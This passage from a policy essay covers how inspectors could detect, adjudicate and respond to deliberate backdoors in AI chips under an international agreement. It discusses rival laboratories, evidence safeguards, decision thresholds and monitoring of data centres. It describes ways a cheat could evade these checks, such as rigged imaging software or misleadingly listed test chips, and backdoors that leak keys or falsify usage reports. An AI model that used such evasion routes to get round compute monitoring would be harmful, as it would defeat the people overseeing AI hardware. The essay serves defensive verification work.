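| Deliberate backdoor | Remains, as properly formed cells | Present in all or only some | Records are missing or false, and the circuit defeats an agreed rule |

The last two are the hardest to tell apart. A genuine revision could contain a backdoor, and a government could have prepared false records in advance. Inspectors should therefore send any revision back to the design reviewers, even if its records look correct. A company that forgot to report a harmless repair has still broken the rules, but the parties can resolve that by approving the new layout and recording its hash.

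Inspectors can learn little about how many chips are altered from finding just one. If they find one altered chip among 100, the shipment could plausibly contain from about 300 to 60,000 altered chips. But the next search is much easier because they know where on the chip to look. At the Bochum microscope's speed, photographing a square a tenth of a millimetre wide takes about 22 minutes. One microscope could photograph that spot on 3,330 chips in around seven weeks, not counting the time to prepare them.

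If engineers can work out from the images what input activates the circuit, they can try it on every chip still in the warehouse, which may let inspectors avoid destroying more chips. They should start with a few isolated chips, since the input might disable them.

### When the laboratory destroys the evidence

A laboratory that destroys a chip could invent an alteration or conceal a real one. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, the workshop notes on the Flashbots forum, raises this problem without settling it. One open question in the notes is whether a laboratory could stop halfway and use what is left of the chip to support its claim.

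After imaging from the back, another laboratory can often examine the same die, because the process ruins the chip but leaves its cells in place. Stripping the wiring destroys each layer in turn, so before removing a layer, the laboratory should finish checking its images and let the other side see any mismatch.

United Nations weapons inspectors faced a similar dispute in Iraq in 1998. Iraq said it had never filled certain missile warheads with chemical weapons, but an American laboratory found traces of the nerve agent VX on some of the warhead fragments. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal* reports that Iraq accused the laboratory of fabricating its results. A year earlier, Iraq had accepted findings from the same laboratory when they supported its account of where it had made and dumped VX.

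The inspectors then had more fragments tested. According to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), the American laboratory found no traces of chemical weapons on a second set, and a Swiss laboratory found none either. A French laboratory reported a possible trace of nerve agent in one sample, though its experts said that detergent could also explain it. Twenty-one experts from seven countries, including China and Russia, unanimously judged all the data valid. But there was "no obvious explanation" for why some other compounds were common in the later samples and absent from the first. The experts recommended asking Iraq about the origin and history of the fragments.

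The later tests couldn't confirm or refute the first because most of them used different fragments. Chip inspectors can avoid this problem by giving both laboratories the same die. Several other safeguards would help, though a determined cheat could get around any one of them.

Witnesses from both sides can watch the laboratory open the sealed container, prepare the die and photograph any suspicious spot again. Nobody can usefully watch a microscope for months, so cameras would have to record the rest of the work. Witnesses can prevent a crude swap, but they can't see whether someone has rigged the imaging software.

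For every chip they image, inspectors could also seal two more from the same wafer as retained samples. If the foundry altered the mask, those chips will have the same change, and anyone can check them later. They are less useful if a packager swapped a single die, because the retained chips would be unaltered and an honest laboratory might look as if it had made up its finding.

To protect the record, the microscope signs each image as it takes it, and both sides receive the hash before anyone starts the analysis. After that, nobody can add or erase a cell in an image without changing the hash. The signature doesn't prove that the right chip was under the microscope, or that the microscope wasn't rigged to produce false images.

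Rival laboratories are probably the strongest safeguard. The chipmaker's side has a reason to conceal a backdoor and the other side may have a reason to invent one, so a finding that both confirm is hard to dismiss. If each laboratory has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising an alteration, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will report it but only an 81 per cent chance that both will. A report from one laboratory should therefore be enough to start an investigation, but establishing a violation should require more evidence.

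Hiding deliberately altered chips among the samples can expose a careless laboratory, but it also creates disputes. The workshop notes leave open what to do if a laboratory passes a chip that the maker lists as altered. The laboratory may have missed the change, or the maker may have listed an unaltered chip to discredit the laboratory. A dishonest maker could also list chips with real backdoors, so that it could claim they were test chips if someone found them. To prevent this, both sides should make the test chips together, agree on their number and know exactly what changes they contain.

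### Who decides, and how sure they must be

In the H20 dispute, the Chinese regulator both accused Nvidia and demanded an explanation. It acted under China's own cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, according to the translated notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, rejected secret backdoors and recommended "rigorous internal testing, independent validation". But the US and Chinese governments had not agreed on a body to do that validation.

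An agreement could set up that body in different ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an inspected country may trust a third party more easily than a rival's inspectors. However, a third party would take longer to set up and wouldn't have a major state's intelligence services. The IAEA reports serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and governments decide what to do. This would work poorly for chips because the United States and China could each veto Security Council action.

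It would be better to have a technical panel decide whether a circuit differs from the approved layout and what the circuit does, and to leave penalties to governments. If the panel needed unanimity, the accused side's experts could block every finding. It could instead require a majority that included at least one member from outside the accuser's bloc, and publish any dissent. Some consequences, such as a halt to new shipments, should follow from the panel's finding without another vote.

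The panel also has to know how sure to be before acting. Suppose F is the cost of acting against a sound shipment, and M is the cost of failing to act against an altered one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a backdoor is higher than:

> F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a backdoor would do nine times as much harm as a false accusation, an accusation is justified once the probability of a backdoor exceeds 10 per cent. Asking the maker a question takes almost no effort, so a much weaker suspicion will justify it. Switching off a million AI chips requires a stronger suspicion than asking a question does, because at $30,000 each and with a working life of four years, the chips would lose about $600 million in value for every month they sat idle.

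Inspectors could reach these thresholds one check at a time. Suppose one shipment in 20 contains 1,000 altered chips, and any inspection has a 10 per cent chance of a false mismatch that survives the first recheck. In the worked case, a surviving mismatch would have about a 4 per cent chance of being real. Suppose a second laboratory confirms 90 per cent of real alterations and 5 per cent of false mismatches. Its confirmation would raise the probability to 44 per cent, and another independent confirmation would raise it to 93 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, and the checks may not be independent if both laboratories examine the same damaged die.

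*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses that escalate in a similar way. The inspecting side could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious area more closely, and then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. It could also impose partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a state couldn't get away with a series of violations by keeping each one unclear. For example, if four unrelated cases each have a 30 per cent chance of being a real violation, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one is.

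Political pressure can push the threshold too high. A government that depends on a foundry's chips may accept a weak explanation rather than lose its supply. The IAEA had a similar problem with "special inspections". Baker describes how these came to imply that the agency already had credible evidence of a violation, so it rarely used them. It didn't carry one out in Syria after Israel bombed a building that news outlets suspected of housing a reactor. Many states later accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit suspicious places with much less political difficulty.

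For chips, the parties could make the follow-up steps automatic. If a mismatch remained after a recheck, they would examine a second chip, send a request to the maker and involve a second laboratory, without anyone having to make an accusation. This also protects the maker, because a rival could otherwise use weak suspicions to see more of its design. Each request should cover only the affected area and the circuits connected to it.

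### Chips already in use

By the time inspectors confirm a backdoor, many of the affected chips may be running in data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists three options for flawed hardware: stop using it, verify its use by other means, or revoke its keys. The right choice depends on what the backdoor does.

| What the backdoor does | First response | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
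| Bypasses the licence | Locate and seal the affected chips, or monitor their use from outside | Withholding new licences won't stop them |
| Allows a remote shutdown | Cut the chips off from outside networks before announcing the finding | Whoever holds the trigger may still find another way to send it |
| Leaks keys or models | Move valuable models elsewhere and replace the keys | Nobody can recover what has already leaked |
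| Falsifies usage reports | Reject reports from affected chips | Earlier reports are no longer reliable either |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that an agreement could disable chips by not renewing their operating licences. This would help against a leak or a false report if the licence checker itself were sound, but not against a backdoor that lets chips run without a licence, which is the kind that matters most for illicit training.

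External monitoring could allow owners to keep using the chips for a while. Inspectors might measure a data centre's power use or record the data passing between its chips, then compare the results with the work the owner declared. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, some monitoring devices could be fitted to existing hardware, but the methods still need considerable research and would leave a margin of error. They are better at detecting thousands of misused chips than a single chip that leaks a model.

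A firmware update might also block the backdoor, as Linux's update did for the GhostWrite flaw. The design reviewers would have to check that the update closes every route to the circuit. If the design house planted the backdoor, the reviewers couldn't trust its assurances and would need to review the new firmware as thoroughly as the old.

Replacing the chips would take months, because a foundry would have to make new wafers, and a million replacements at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. If the owners had to pay, they would have a strong reason to hide affected chips or dispute the finding. The agreement should make the responsible company or government pay, with a common fund to cover the cost until the parties establish who is responsible.

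Inspectors should tell owners privately about a backdoor before publishing technical details, because countries outside the agreement may use the same chips and an attacker could exploit them. The delay should be short and fixed in advance, so that no government can keep the backdoor for its own use. When owners replace their chips, a trusted facility could destroy the old ones under supervision, as Aarne and Petrie propose for failed devices. The parties should keep a few hundred of the old chips under both sides' seals, in case the accused government later claims that the backdoor never existed.
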